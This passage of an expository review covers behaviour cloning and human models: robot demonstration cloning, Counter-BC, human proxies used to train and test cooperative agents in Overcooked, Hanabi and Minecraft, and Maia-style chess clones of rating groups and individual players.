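Park and Levine's best guess is that an overfitted clone finds the most similar moment in its demonstrations and repeats the actions that followed, which keeps the robot close to states it was trained on. Their evidence for this is only indirect. If they are right, an overfitted clone may control the robot well but estimate the person's policy poorly, because it reproduces particular demonstrations and is worse at predicting what the person would do in a new one.

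### Rescaling the inputs

The clearest lesson about people's features in OCBench comes from changing only the units. Park and Levine trained clones on four versions of the same information: one with position coordinates multiplied by 10, one with them multiplied by 0.1, one with hand-chosen scales and one with standardised scales. All four had unlimited data and nearly identical training and held-out losses, but their success rates differed substantially.

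Suppose, for example, that a person slows their hand as it nears a cup, so that its speed is proportional to the remaining distance. The clone receives that distance as two numbers. One comes from a camera, and the other comes from the arm's joint angles and is correct only if the cup is in its usual place. The cup is in its usual place in every demonstration, so the two numbers are always equal. A linear clone can therefore rely on either number, or on any mixture of them, with the same loss.

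The choice then depends on the training procedure. If the weights start at zero and are adjusted by gradient descent, a joint-based number multiplied by c contributes c²/(1 + c²) of the prediction: half for c = 1, 99% for c = 10 and 1% for c = 0.1. When someone moves the cup, the clone trained with c = 10 reaches close to the cup's old position, while the one trained with c = 0.1 reaches close to the new position.

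These demonstrations contain no information about which number the person used. Someone who examined the clone with c = 10 would conclude that the person ignores the cup, but that conclusion would result from the designer's choice of units. OCBench is less extreme, because objects move between demonstrations and the losses were not exactly equal, but clones with nearly equal losses still behaved very differently.

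One of Spencer's conditions for cloning to succeed was that the demonstrations cover every situation. Careful demonstrations that stay on the path never meet this condition, however many there are, so recording more of them does not identify φ_H, the features the person uses.

Evidence from states outside the demonstrations helps in judging a clone. Park and Levine ran their clones and used the scripted demonstrator to compute what it would have done in the states they reached. The clones' errors in those states tracked their success better than held-out error did. With a human demonstrator, the equivalent is to ask the person what they would do in those states, as DAgger does, or to move the cup and watch how they respond.

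### Estimating what the person meant

People also make mistakes when they demonstrate, especially with an unfamiliar joystick. Ordinary cloning estimates the policy a person actually follows, but *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, by Sagheb and Losey, presents a method called Counter-BC that tries to estimate the policy the person intends to convey.

For each recorded action, Counter-BC considers all actions within a distance Δ as actions the person might have meant. The loss for one decision is

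H − log Z

where Z is the probability that the policy puts on this set of actions, and H is the entropy of the policy within the set. The loss is lowest when the policy confidently chooses one action in the set, whichever it is.

Suppose someone pushes the joystick by 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4 at three similar moments. With Δ = 0.4, a steady push of 0.5 is within Δ of all three, so Counter-BC does not penalise it. Ordinary cloning penalises the steady push because it differs from each recorded one, which encourages a flexible network to reproduce the variation. Networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so Counter-BC usually learns the steady push.

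At Δ = 0 the method is ordinary behaviour cloning. If Δ is large enough to include every action, any confident policy has the lowest possible loss, so the demonstrations no longer matter. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5 when actions are scaled to a maximum size of 1, with larger values for less skilled teachers.

Researchers tested Counter-BC with 20 students who used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey. Each student practised for a few minutes and then recorded two minutes of play, including misses and off-centre hits. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained clones on random samples of 200 to 3,200 decisions, or 10 to 160 seconds of play. They trained each method 50 times.

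The arm trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often than the arm trained by ordinary cloning (p < 0.001). It also did better than arms trained by two variants of cloning, one that gives more weight to states where the demonstrators seem expert and one that favours their most common actions. It took less time per hit than all three. Its distance travelled per hit did not differ significantly from that of the expertise-weighted arm, which mostly stayed near its starting position and missed the puck.

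The significance tests compare 50 rounds of training on recordings from the same 20 people. They show that the advantage isn't due to chance in which decisions were sampled, but they are weaker evidence of how the method would perform with other teachers. Data from robomimic's six operators provides some further support, with Counter-BC's success rate on the can task 21% higher in relative terms than ordinary cloning's.

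Counter-BC assumes that all the teachers are trying to convey the same policy. This assumption justifies pooling demonstrations from 20 people, which the researchers who cloned pilots had advised against. If half the teachers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, Counter-BC will probably learn only one of the two routes. If the teachers have different goals, it may learn one person's task and fail to learn the other's. Sagheb and Losey acknowledge both limits, and suggest separating the demonstrations by intent before training when goals differ.

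Counter-BC also assumes that small irregularities are mistakes. An air hockey player might hit the puck off-centre on purpose, to bounce it off the side of the table. If a straight shot is within Δ of that movement, Counter-BC may learn the straight shot instead. The recorded action is the same whether the shot was accidental or deliberate, and the designer sets Δ by guessing how often people slip and by how much. Asking the players would show which shots they meant, but Counter-BC is designed to work without such questions.

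## Stand-ins for people in Overcooked and Minecraft

Most of the clones described so far did the demonstrator's own job. Researchers also clone people to train a separate assistant that will later work alongside people. The clone, called a *human model*, plays the person's part during training.

Assistants usually learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earn more reward. This takes far more practice than people can supply. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained partners for the cooking game Overcooked. The partners needed millions of steps of play, but the recordings of people covered about 18,000 steps per kitchen.

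*Self-play*, in which a program practises with copies of itself, needs no model of human behaviour. It has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, but Carroll and colleagues argue that it suits competition much better than cooperation. In one of their examples, a program playing against a person picks a move that should earn 3 points, and gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the program picks a move that would earn the team 8 points if the partner responded perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and the team gets 1 point, the lowest score in the game.

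### Cloning a cook

The cooking game is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook moves in one of four directions, waits, or uses whatever is in front of them. There are five kitchens, including Coordination Ring, a loop where cooks going in opposite directions collide, and Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup without the other's help.

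Carroll and colleagues recruited players online and kept 12 to 17 two-player games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They threw out unfinished games and those that scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone, so their clones estimate how reasonably competent pairs play. They split each kitchen's games at random into two halves and trained a clone on each half, so each clone learned from only six to nine games. They used one clone to help train partners and the other, the *proxy*, to stand in for an unfamiliar person in tests.

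With so few games, a network given the whole kitchen as input would struggle to generalise. Carroll and colleagues instead gave their clones 64 hand-designed features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, the nearest plate and the nearest pot at each stage of cooking. These features have similar values in similar situations, even in different corners of a kitchen, so the clone can learn from those situations together. But they are the designers' guess at what a cook pays attention to, and the clone can't reveal anything that the guess left out. They also describe only the current moment, so the clone can't notice that a partner always goes clockwise and adjust, as a person might.

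The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone take a random action after three steps in the same place. They saw no significant side effects, though the rule probably interrupts some ordinary waiting. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) reports that 40% to 65% of people's actions in a later set of Overcooked recordings were waits, probably because the game runs too fast for people to act usefully at every step. If someone waits at random half the time, one in eight runs of three steps is all waiting.

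In three of the kitchens, most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as an average human player. In Forced Coordination and a kitchen called Counter Circuit, they did much worse.

### Partners trained with the clone

To train a partner, Carroll and colleagues put the clone into the game and used reinforcement learning to find the best way to play with it. In most kitchens they had to start with self-play and bring in the clone gradually, because partners that practised with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the work.

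Partners trained by self-play scored far lower with the proxy than with copies of themselves. They struggled to match even a behaviour clone in the same role. The partner trained with the clone scored much higher, though not as high as one trained with the proxy itself.

Self-play partners learned habits that only their copies shared. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they relied on everyone going round in one direction for each part of the task, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

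A further experiment replaced reinforcement learning with a planner that chose its moves using the human model's predictions. The clones always took their most probable action, which kept the planning manageable. The planner did well when it had an exact copy of the proxy, but when it planned with the other clone, it and the proxy often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. The two clones came from random halves of the same recordings, so a modest error in the estimate was enough to cause this.

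Carroll and colleagues then tested three kinds of partner with 60 people. Each person played all five kitchens with one kind of partner. The clone-trained partner scored significantly higher overall than partners trained by self-play (p = 0.01) or within a small population of programs (p < 0.01). It was the best in three kitchens and roughly level with the best alternative in the other two. In some cases it did significantly better with a person than two people did together.

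The advantage was smaller than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play partners. In one kitchen, for example, these partners always carried soup out by the same route, even if someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. The proxy couldn't learn this, so it made the self-play partners look worse than they were.

The advantage over self-play is statistically significant only if uncooperative games are excluded (p = 0.06 with them included). Before the analysis, Carroll and colleagues removed 41 of the 300 games, including many in which the person mainly watched the program or got in its way. They suspect that these players were testing the program's limits. An assistant in general use would presumably have such users too.

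It is also unclear whether the clone helped because it resembled people or just because its erratic play forced its partner to cope with more situations. Carroll and colleagues do not rule out the second explanation, but they think it unlikely because training within a population should also have made partners more adaptable, yet it didn't solve the problem.

### Testing with a second clone

Researchers have since adopted the proxy as a standard test. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) calls tests with unfamiliar programs, including a proxy clone, "a cheap proxy of performance with humans", and uses them to choose which programs to try with people. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) averages scores across six test partners, one of which is a clone.

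Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) still used the 2019 recordings in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They fitted their proxy to 30% of the games, or five games in each of four kitchens and three in Forced Coordination.

A proxy score shows whether a program can cooperate with a partner it has never practised with and whose habits and mistakes come at least partly from people. The test is inexpensive, and anyone with the clone can repeat it. In 2019 the test exposed a weakness of self-play that tests with people then confirmed, so a low score is a useful warning.

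A high score is much weaker evidence. Suppose that 30% of pairs go anticlockwise round Coordination Ring. The chance that none of five recorded games includes such a pair is 0.7⁵, or 17%, and for three games it is 34%. If none does, the proxy would probably never go anticlockwise, and the score would not measure how well a program copes with people who do. Running the proxy for thousands more games would shrink the error bars on the score but would not fix this, because the proxy would still be based on the same few people.

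The two clones also share their faults, because they use the same features and the same kind of network. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the training clone is probably closer to the proxy than to a real person. They trained five versions of each and chose by hand, aiming for a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training clone. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does not report proxy scores for partners trained with human clones, because such partners can easily exploit the proxy in ways that would not work with people.

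A clone may also be too weak to test a good partner. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) adds skilled programs as test partners because limited human data restricts what the clone can do.

Average scores can also hide failures in unusual situations. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, wrote tests for situations where the right response is obvious. In one, the partner stands still, as if the person had left the keyboard, and the program should deliver the waiting soup itself. None of the programs they trained passed more than 65% of the tests. When they started practice games from situations taken from human play, the pass rate rose noticeably, but the average score with 20 held-out human models stayed the same or fell, so the average alone would not have shown the improvement.

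Knott and colleagues had first tried testing with people, but found that they varied so much that a clear result would have needed a huge sample. A proxy gives steadier results partly because it is a single player. However, an assistant has to handle the variation between people, and testing with a proxy removes most of it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their program with 73 people in two of the five kitchens, where it scored significantly higher than the alternatives. The evidence for the other three kitchens comes from the proxy and from games between programs.

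Researchers have had much more data for Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about what to play. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built their human proxies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. They judged that cloning alone would still cope poorly with unfamiliar positions, so they trained each clone further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original clone to keep its play human-like.

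They also keep the proxies on their own server. Other researchers must register an experiment in advance to get 1,000 games with the proxies, which makes it harder to tune a program to a proxy's quirks. But all the recorded players used the same family of conventions, so the proxies can't show how a program would do with people who don't know those conventions.

### A prior towards good play

Hand-designed features are one response to scarce data, but someone has to design them for each task. Yang and colleagues wanted a human model that would work in kitchens absent from its training data, where a suitable list of features would be hard to write. They gave their clone the full state of the kitchen, which took 910 numbers, and made up for the lack of data by assuming that people play more like an expert than like someone pressing buttons at random.

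They first trained a network by self-play on a huge variety of kitchens until it played almost optimally. They then started cloning from that network's weights instead of the usual random ones. The network had already learned the basics of the game, such as what to do with onions, so it only had to learn from the human data how people differ from an expert.

The demonstrator was a simulated human, a program that planned its next task and waited at random half the time. On five new kitchens, the ordinary clone had a lower cross-entropy (1.60) than the clone that started from expert play (1.70), but it delivered no soups, while the other clone scored much closer to the simulated human. A third version, which kept the expert's early layers fixed, had a cross-entropy of 1.61 and also delivered soups.

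The ordinary clone had kept its loss down mainly by predicting "wait" too often. For a demonstrator who waits half the time, a model that ignored the kitchen and assigned a probability of 0.5 to waiting and 0.1 to each of the five other actions would have a cross-entropy of about 1.50. All three clones had slightly higher cross-entropy than that in new kitchens. So the loss could hardly distinguish a clone that could cook from one that couldn't, much as held-out error failed to reveal that the robot arm never left its resting position.

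Yang and colleagues then trained partners with each human model. Partners trained with the ordinary clone did worse than partners trained by self-play, so training with a bad human model can be worse than training without one. Partners trained with the expert-based clones did best in almost all the kitchens, though sometimes by small margins.

The experiment probably makes the method look better than it is. A planner that waits half the time is almost a slowed-down expert, the kind of demonstrator that an expert prior suits best. Real people may have habits further from expert play, but Yang and colleagues did not test their partners with real people.

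The prior also affects what we can learn about a person from the clone. Starting from expert play has much the same effect as adding imaginary turns to the cyclist's record. Where there is little recorded play, the clone plays like an expert because the designer assumed that people do, and its output doesn't show which actions come from the data and which from that assumption.

### A different partner in every game

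A single clone trained on several people's play may also behave in ways that none of them would. For example, if half the players in Coordination Ring go clockwise and half go anticlockwise, a clone without memory may keep switching direction.

Liang and colleagues address this with a method called GAMMA, which models a range of players instead of one. It uses a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained together:

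1. The encoder reads a complete game and summarises how one player behaved as a short list of numbers, z. These numbers might capture the player's skill, speed or preferred route.
2. The decoder predicts that player's next action from z and the game so far.
3. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises values of z that stray far from a standard bell curve.

To create a practice partner, the computer draws a random z from the bell curve and keeps it for the whole game. A partner that starts out moving clockwise can therefore keep doing so, and the next partner may move counterclockwise.

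Human games are scarce, so Liang and colleagues trained the method mostly on games between programs. They then fine-tuned it on 20 to 50 human games and calculated the average z of those games. Drawing new values of z around that average gives practice partners that resemble the recorded people more than the programs.

Eighty people played with nine kinds of partner in two difficult kitchens. GAMMA trained on both kinds of data scored 60% higher than the best earlier method in one kitchen and 43% higher in the other. GAMMA trained on human games alone beat the ordinary clone in only one kitchen, so much of the benefit seems to come from combining the two kinds of data.

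The generated partners are only as varied as the recorded games they are based on. One kitchen allowed tomato soup as well as onion soup, but one set of programs never learned to use tomatoes. GAMMA trained on their games also never learned to use them, and cooperated badly with people. A partner drawn from between two recorded styles may also play like no real person. This matters less when the partners are used for practice than when they are used to estimate how people play.

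The study is also relevant to whether a training partner's resemblance to people matters. Liang and colleagues note that earlier work found that partners trained only with programs did better than those trained with a clone. In their own, more complex kitchen, the clone-trained partner was the best of the earlier methods. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 program trained with no human data and did well with people, but their test with people did not include a clone-trained partner.

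### An assistant that can't see the blueprint

In Overcooked, both players know the goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder problem in a version of Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. A person sees a transparent blueprint of a house and starts to build it. The assistant can't see the blueprint, so it has to infer the goal from the person's actions. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and over 20,000 possible actions.

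Here the human model affects what the assistant infers as well as how it cooperates. Suppose only two houses are possible and equally likely, and the person places a block that belongs in the first but not the second. The assistant should assign the first house a probability of 99.9% if its human model places 999 blocks in 1,000 correctly, but only 90% if the model places nine in ten correctly. An assistant trained with an unrealistically careful human model would therefore treat people's mistakes as stronger evidence of which house they want than they are.

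Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers trained one clone on each half and a combined clone on all 18 sessions. For comparison, they trained two reward-maximising models to build houses as efficiently as possible, without human data.

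| Human model | Cross-entropy on people building alone | House built after 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising, with search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Combined clone | 1.89 | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, using the combined clone | 1.98 | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% |

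A cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the clone typically gave a probability of about 15% to the person's next action, which is high with so many possible actions. The PPO model typically gave it a probability of about one in 200,000. Spreading the probability evenly over 20,000 actions would give a cross-entropy of 9.9, so the PPO model predicted people worse than a uniform guess would. This is because it put most of its probability on the efficient action, and people often did something else.

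But after ten minutes the clone had completed only 41% of the house, compared with 80% for people. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this slowness to compounding error, which the cross-entropy doesn't measure.

Removing the person's previous action from the clone's inputs made its predictions much worse, raising the cross-entropy from 1.89 to 2.40, but the clone then built slightly more of the house in ten minutes (44%). This resembles the copycat problem in driving. The previous action may still belong in an estimate of the person's policy, because people do carry on with what they were doing.

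### Planning with the clone as a prior

The piKL model in the table combines the clone with planning. Before each action, it runs many short simulations of what might happen next. Each simulation tries the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × π(a|s) × √N / (1 + n(a))

- Q(a) is the average reward that followed action a in earlier simulations.
- π(a|s) is the probability that the clone gives to the action.
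- N is the number of simulations so far, and n(a) is how many of them tried a.
- c is a number that the designer sets.

The second term is large for actions to which the clone assigns high probability, and shrinks as the search tries them. The search therefore tries an action often if it leads to a good result or if a person would probably take it. The model then chooses among actions roughly in proportion to how often the search tried them. This approximates the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty for diverging from the clone. The Hanabi proxies use the same idea, but piKL corrects the clone by planning at each move instead of by further training.

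Suppose the clone gives standing still a probability of 80% and placing a correct block 20%, and their values Q are 0 and 1. After 100 simulations, the search has tried standing still about 77 times with c = 50, 74 times with c = 30, and 55 times with c = 10. Lowering c moves the model away from the clone and towards efficient building.

The experiments show the same trade-off. With c = 50, piKL had a cross-entropy of 1.91 and built 65% of the house in ten minutes. With c = 10, the figures were 2.28 and 82%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose c = 30, which gave 1.98 and 75%.

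The model that best predicted people's actions was therefore not the one that built most like them. Adding planning to the clones trained on only half the sessions also made each one's predictions slightly worse and its building speed much closer to a person's. A small change in the probabilities at each step can leave the average accuracy of the predictions almost unchanged while keeping the model out of situations where the clone would make mistakes.

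Laidlaw and colleagues chose c partly to match human speed, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. A model can also build at a human pace without building the way people do. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could earn the same reward as the demonstrators by memorising their games. The planning in piKL uses the blueprint and the rules of the game, so when it helps the clone recover from an unfamiliar situation, it shows how a competent builder might recover but provides no evidence of how these five people would.

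Planning also makes predictions harder to score, because the search never tries most of the 20,000 actions and gives them a probability of zero. If a person takes one of those actions, the cross-entropy becomes infinite. To avoid this, Laidlaw and colleagues used a formula for the probabilities the search would approach with unlimited simulations, which are all above zero.

### Which human model trained the best assistant

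Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of eight human models: the two reward-maximising models, the three clones, and the three piKL models that used those clones. They tested every assistant with every human model, measuring how much of the house the pair finished and how many blocks the human model had to place or break. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best on both measures, and those trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst.

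This comparison has the same weakness as other proxy tests. It used the eight human models themselves to evaluate the assistants, and three of those were piKL models. In the later study with people, Laidlaw and colleagues used only the assistant trained with the combined piKL model, so nobody knows whether people would find an assistant trained with the plain clone less helpful.

A cloned assistant served as a comparison for the assistant trained by reinforcement learning. It learned first from 10,000 sessions generated by the combined clone, with the blueprints hidden, and then by imitating the experienced player who had helped in half of the recorded sessions. When the combined piKL model played the person, the cloned assistant built about 3% of the house and the assistant trained by reinforcement learning built 26%.

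Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each kind of help. They rated the cloned assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, the piKL-trained assistant 3.1 and an expert human helper 4.0. People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the piKL-trained assistant than alone. When that assistant had built a wall too tall and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it would often remove the rest.

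## Chess players cloned from millions of games and from twenty

The human models in Overcooked and Minecraft learned from a few dozen recordings at most, but far more data is available for chess. By 2020 people had played over a billion games on Lichess, a free website that publishes them. Each record contains every position, the move played and the time left on the clock. Each player also has a rating, which goes up after a win and down after a loss. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four.

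Researchers can therefore measure very precisely how well a clone predicts held-out moves. With half a million test positions, chance shifts a clone's measured accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point. They also have enough data to clone players of different skill levels separately, and even individual players.

### Why each clone is best near its own level

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine clones that each imitate players of one level. Each clone learned from 12 million games in which both players had ratings in the same band, such as 1500 to 1599. The network resembles that of AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself, but Maia is trained to predict the next move in human games. Its input is the current board and the previous 12 moves, six by each player.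 It predicts the move to which it gives the highest probability, without searching through possible continuations.

Each band's test set contains 10,000 other games, or about 500,000 positions. The researchers left out each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Accuracy is the share of the remaining positions in which the clone predicted the move the person played.

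| Program | Highest accuracy | Band in which it was highest |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1300 | 51.8% | 1400 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia 1700 | 52.7% | 1800 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Leela (open-source version of AlphaZero), strongest tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish (conventional chess program), deepest search tested | 41.1% | 1900 |

Each Maia is most accurate for players near the rating band it learned from, and less accurate for players rated above or below it. Suppose a position offers a pawn that is a trap. Of players rated 1100, 60% take the pawn and 40% retreat. At 1500 the split is 45% to 55%, and at 1900 it is 25% to 75%. Maia 1100 predicts the capture, which is right for 60% of players at 1100 but only 25% at 1900. Maia 1900 predicts the retreat, which is right for 40% of players at 1100 and 75% at 1900. The rating at which the most common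 move changes varies from position to position, so over many positions a clone agrees most often with players close to its own level.

Most of the peaks are one or two rating bands too high, probably because stronger players are easier to predict. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues found that all the programs predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones, and stronger players make more good moves.

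Before Maia, people usually made a human-like chess opponent by limiting how far ahead a strong program searched. The weakened versions of Stockfish lost more games, but they did not play like weak human players. Every version predicted the moves of players rated 1900 better than those of players rated 1100, and the version that searched deepest was the best predictor at almost every level. Adding even a small search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and giving it earlier moves from the game raised its accuracy by about 3.

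### From Maia to Maia-3

Because the nine clones learned separately, their predictions can conflict for no good reason. Maia might predict that players rated 1300 find the right move in a position, those rated 1400 miss it and those rated 1500 find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that receives both players' ratings as inputs. Each of 11 rating bands has its own *vector*, a learned list of numbers that changes how the network combines what it has computed about the board. The probability it assigned to the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of test positions, compared with 1% for the original clones.

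Maia-2 receives only the current board, whereas Maia-3, the clone in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), also receives the seven previous positions. This improved its predictions substantially, though going back 31 positions brought no significant further gain. Tang and colleagues had argued for Maia-2 that the current position determines what can happen next in chess, and that earlier moves probably had little effect on people's decisions. But people form plans and carry them out over several moves, so the plan is part of φ_H, and the previous positions give the clone some evidence of it. In driving, access to the past caused clones to copy their own earlier actions. A held-out test can't show whether Maia-3 would do the same, because people made all the earlier moves in the test.

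The three clones have been through two different tests, so their published accuracies are comparable only within a column:

| Clone | Maia's 2019 test games | 884,049 positions from 2022 blitz games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.4% (best single clone) | 51.6% (clone nearest each player's rating) |
| Maia-2 | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Maia-3 | – | 57.1% |

In blitz chess, each player has 3 to 8 minutes for the whole game. Monroe and colleagues list the Maia result in the last column as obtained without earlier moves, so Maia would probably score higher with them. The previous record on those positions was 55.9%, set by Allie, a model that used search and had over four times as many parameters as Maia-3.

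No clone could predict moves with 100% accuracy. In the example of the trapped pawn, the best possible prediction for players rated 1500 is right 55% of the time, because those players choose different moves. Part of this variation is human randomness, since one person may choose differently when the same position comes up again. The rest comes from differences between people with the same rating, which a clone of one person could in principle predict. Nobody can measure the limit on accuracy from chess records, because the same position hardly ever recurs after the opening. Maia-3's gain shows that some of what earlier clones could not predict was not random.

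### Five thousand games per person

The first clones of individual players needed a lot of data. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) took the Maia model for players rated 1900 and continued training it on one player's games, adjusting every weight in the network.

| Games the person had played | Accuracy of the nearest Maia | Accuracy after training on the person |
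|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

When trained on 1,000 games, the personal clone was worse than the general one. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted, learning chance features of those particular games. With 5,000 or more games the personal clone was better, and its advantage was still growing at 40,000.

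The researchers also used the personal clones to identify players. Given 100 games by one of 400 players, they ran every clone on the games and picked the one that predicted the most moves correctly, which belonged to the right player 98% of the time. An advantage of a few percentage points in accuracy is enough because it adds up over many moves. If the 100 games contain 3,000 moves by the player, a clone that is right 55% of the time predicts 150 more of them correctly than one that is right 50% of the time, while chance typically shifts the difference by fewer than 40.

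Much of the evidence of a player's identity came from their choice of opening. When the researchers ignored the first 15 moves by each side, identification from 100 games fell to 55%, although this also left fewer moves to judge by. Mistakes identified players at least as well as good moves did. The clones identified the player 98.9% of the time using only moves that lowered the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. A method that removed mistakes would therefore discard some of the best evidence of who was playing.

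### Twenty games per person

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, estimate that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. Their two-stage method, Maia4All, is meant for players with fewer games.

The first stage, which they call enrichment, prepares the network:

1. Choose the most active players in each of Maia-2's 11 rating bands. These are the *prototypes*, and each contributes up to about 2,500 games.
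2. Give each prototype a vector of their own, which starts as a copy of the vector for their rating band.
3. Train the network and all the vectors together to predict the prototypes' moves.

A change in the vector affects the enriched network's predictions more than it affected Maia-2's, because the enriched network has to distinguish hundreds of individuals rather than 11 groups.

The second stage, democratization, adds a new player:

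1. A separate network, trained to recognise the prototypes from their moves, reads the new player's games and estimates how closely they match each prototype.
2. The new player's vector starts as a weighted average of the vectors of the closest matches.
3. Training then adjusts this vector to make the new player's recorded moves more probable. The network itself stays fixed.

For example, if the three closest prototypes have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each number in the new vector starts as 0.5 times the corresponding number in the first prototype, plus 0.3 times that in the second and 0.2 times that in the third.

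Tang and colleagues tested the method on 2,048 later moves from each of 110 players who were not prototypes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | 20 games | 50 games | 200 games | 500 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, nothing learned from the player | 51.46 | 51.46 | 51.46 | 51.46 |
| Maia-2 with a personal vector, no enrichment | 51.89 | 51.93 | 51.96 | 51.95 |
| Maia4All, vector starts from the rating band | 52.49 | 52.79 | 52.98 | 53.08 |
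| Maia4All, vector starts from similar prototypes | 53.22 | 53.34 | 53.48 | 53.65 |

With 20 games, Maia4All gains about 1.8 points over Maia-2. The older method gained about as much from 5,000 games, so Tang and colleagues call Maia4All 250 times more data-efficient. But the older method gained more than 5 points with 40,000 games, while going from 20 games to 500 adds less than half a point to Maia4All.

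The test players had also played far more than 20 games, and the researchers hid the rest from the method. Someone who really has played only 20 games is probably still improving, and may be harder to match with a prototype who plays every day.

### What comes from the person and what from the population

In Maia4All, only the vector is specific to the person. The fixed network learned from the prototypes what each number in the vector does, so a new player's clone can differ from other clones only in ways that the network learned to vary. If someone has a habit that no prototype shares, the vector may be unable to represent it.

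This restriction helps when there is little data. When Tang and colleagues let the whole network adapt to a player with about 20 games, accuracy fell from 53.22% to 52.97%, but with about 500 games it rose from 53.65% to 53.95%. The borrowed network works like the imaginary turns added to the cyclist's record, which also mattered less when there was more data.

The starting vector also comes from other players. In the enriched network, before any fitting, the vector for the player's rating band gave an accuracy of 50.08%, and the average of similar prototypes, chosen using 20 of the player's games, gave 51.67%. Fitting the vector to the same 20 games raised accuracy to 53.22%. About half of the total improvement therefore came from finding similar players and half from adjusting the vector to the player's own moves.

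Even the second half may not be entirely personal. The prototypes and the test players all played blitz often, but the published Maia-2 was trained on slower games. If Maia4All was built on that version, fitting the vector could partly correct for the speed of the game, which would improve predictions for any blitz player.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) keeps Maia-3 fixed and adds a small network that adjusts the probabilities of Maia-3's 16 most probable moves. One of the network's inputs is a vector fitted to the individual player. Carlson measured how much this vector reduced cross-entropy for players left out of training. Starting from zero, a vector fitted to 10 of a player's decisions increased cross-entropy by 0.79%. The vector had no net effect at about 60 decisions and reduced cross-entropy by 0.94% at 500.

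Carlson also tried starting from the average vector of known players with similar ratings. This reduced cross-entropy by 0.81% before any fitting and by 0.83% after 10 decisions, so after 10 decisions almost all the benefit of the "personal" vector comes from knowing the player's rating. A simple formula could explain 48% of the variation in players' ratings from these vectors, compared with 12% from vectors that started at zero.

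About 20 games were still enough for the matching network to pick the right player out of 1,100 prototypes 89% of the time. But recognising a player is easier than predicting their next move, because recognition can combine small hints from 800 moves instead of having to get a single move right.

### When a personal vector hardly helps

Two studies from 2026 found that a personal vector barely improves move accuracy. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted vectors to 16 famous players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. They kept Maia-2 fixed and started each vector from the band for players rated over 2000. Mean accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.5%. The largest gain was 1.4 points, for Alexander Alekhine, and accuracy fell slightly for three players.

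This result is more consistent with the earlier ones than it seems. Sogliuzzo and colleagues left out the enrichment stage, so their method resembles the second row of the Maia4All table, where the gain was also about half a point. Champions are also far stronger than most of the players Maia-2 learned from, and a vector can't add knowledge that the network lacks.

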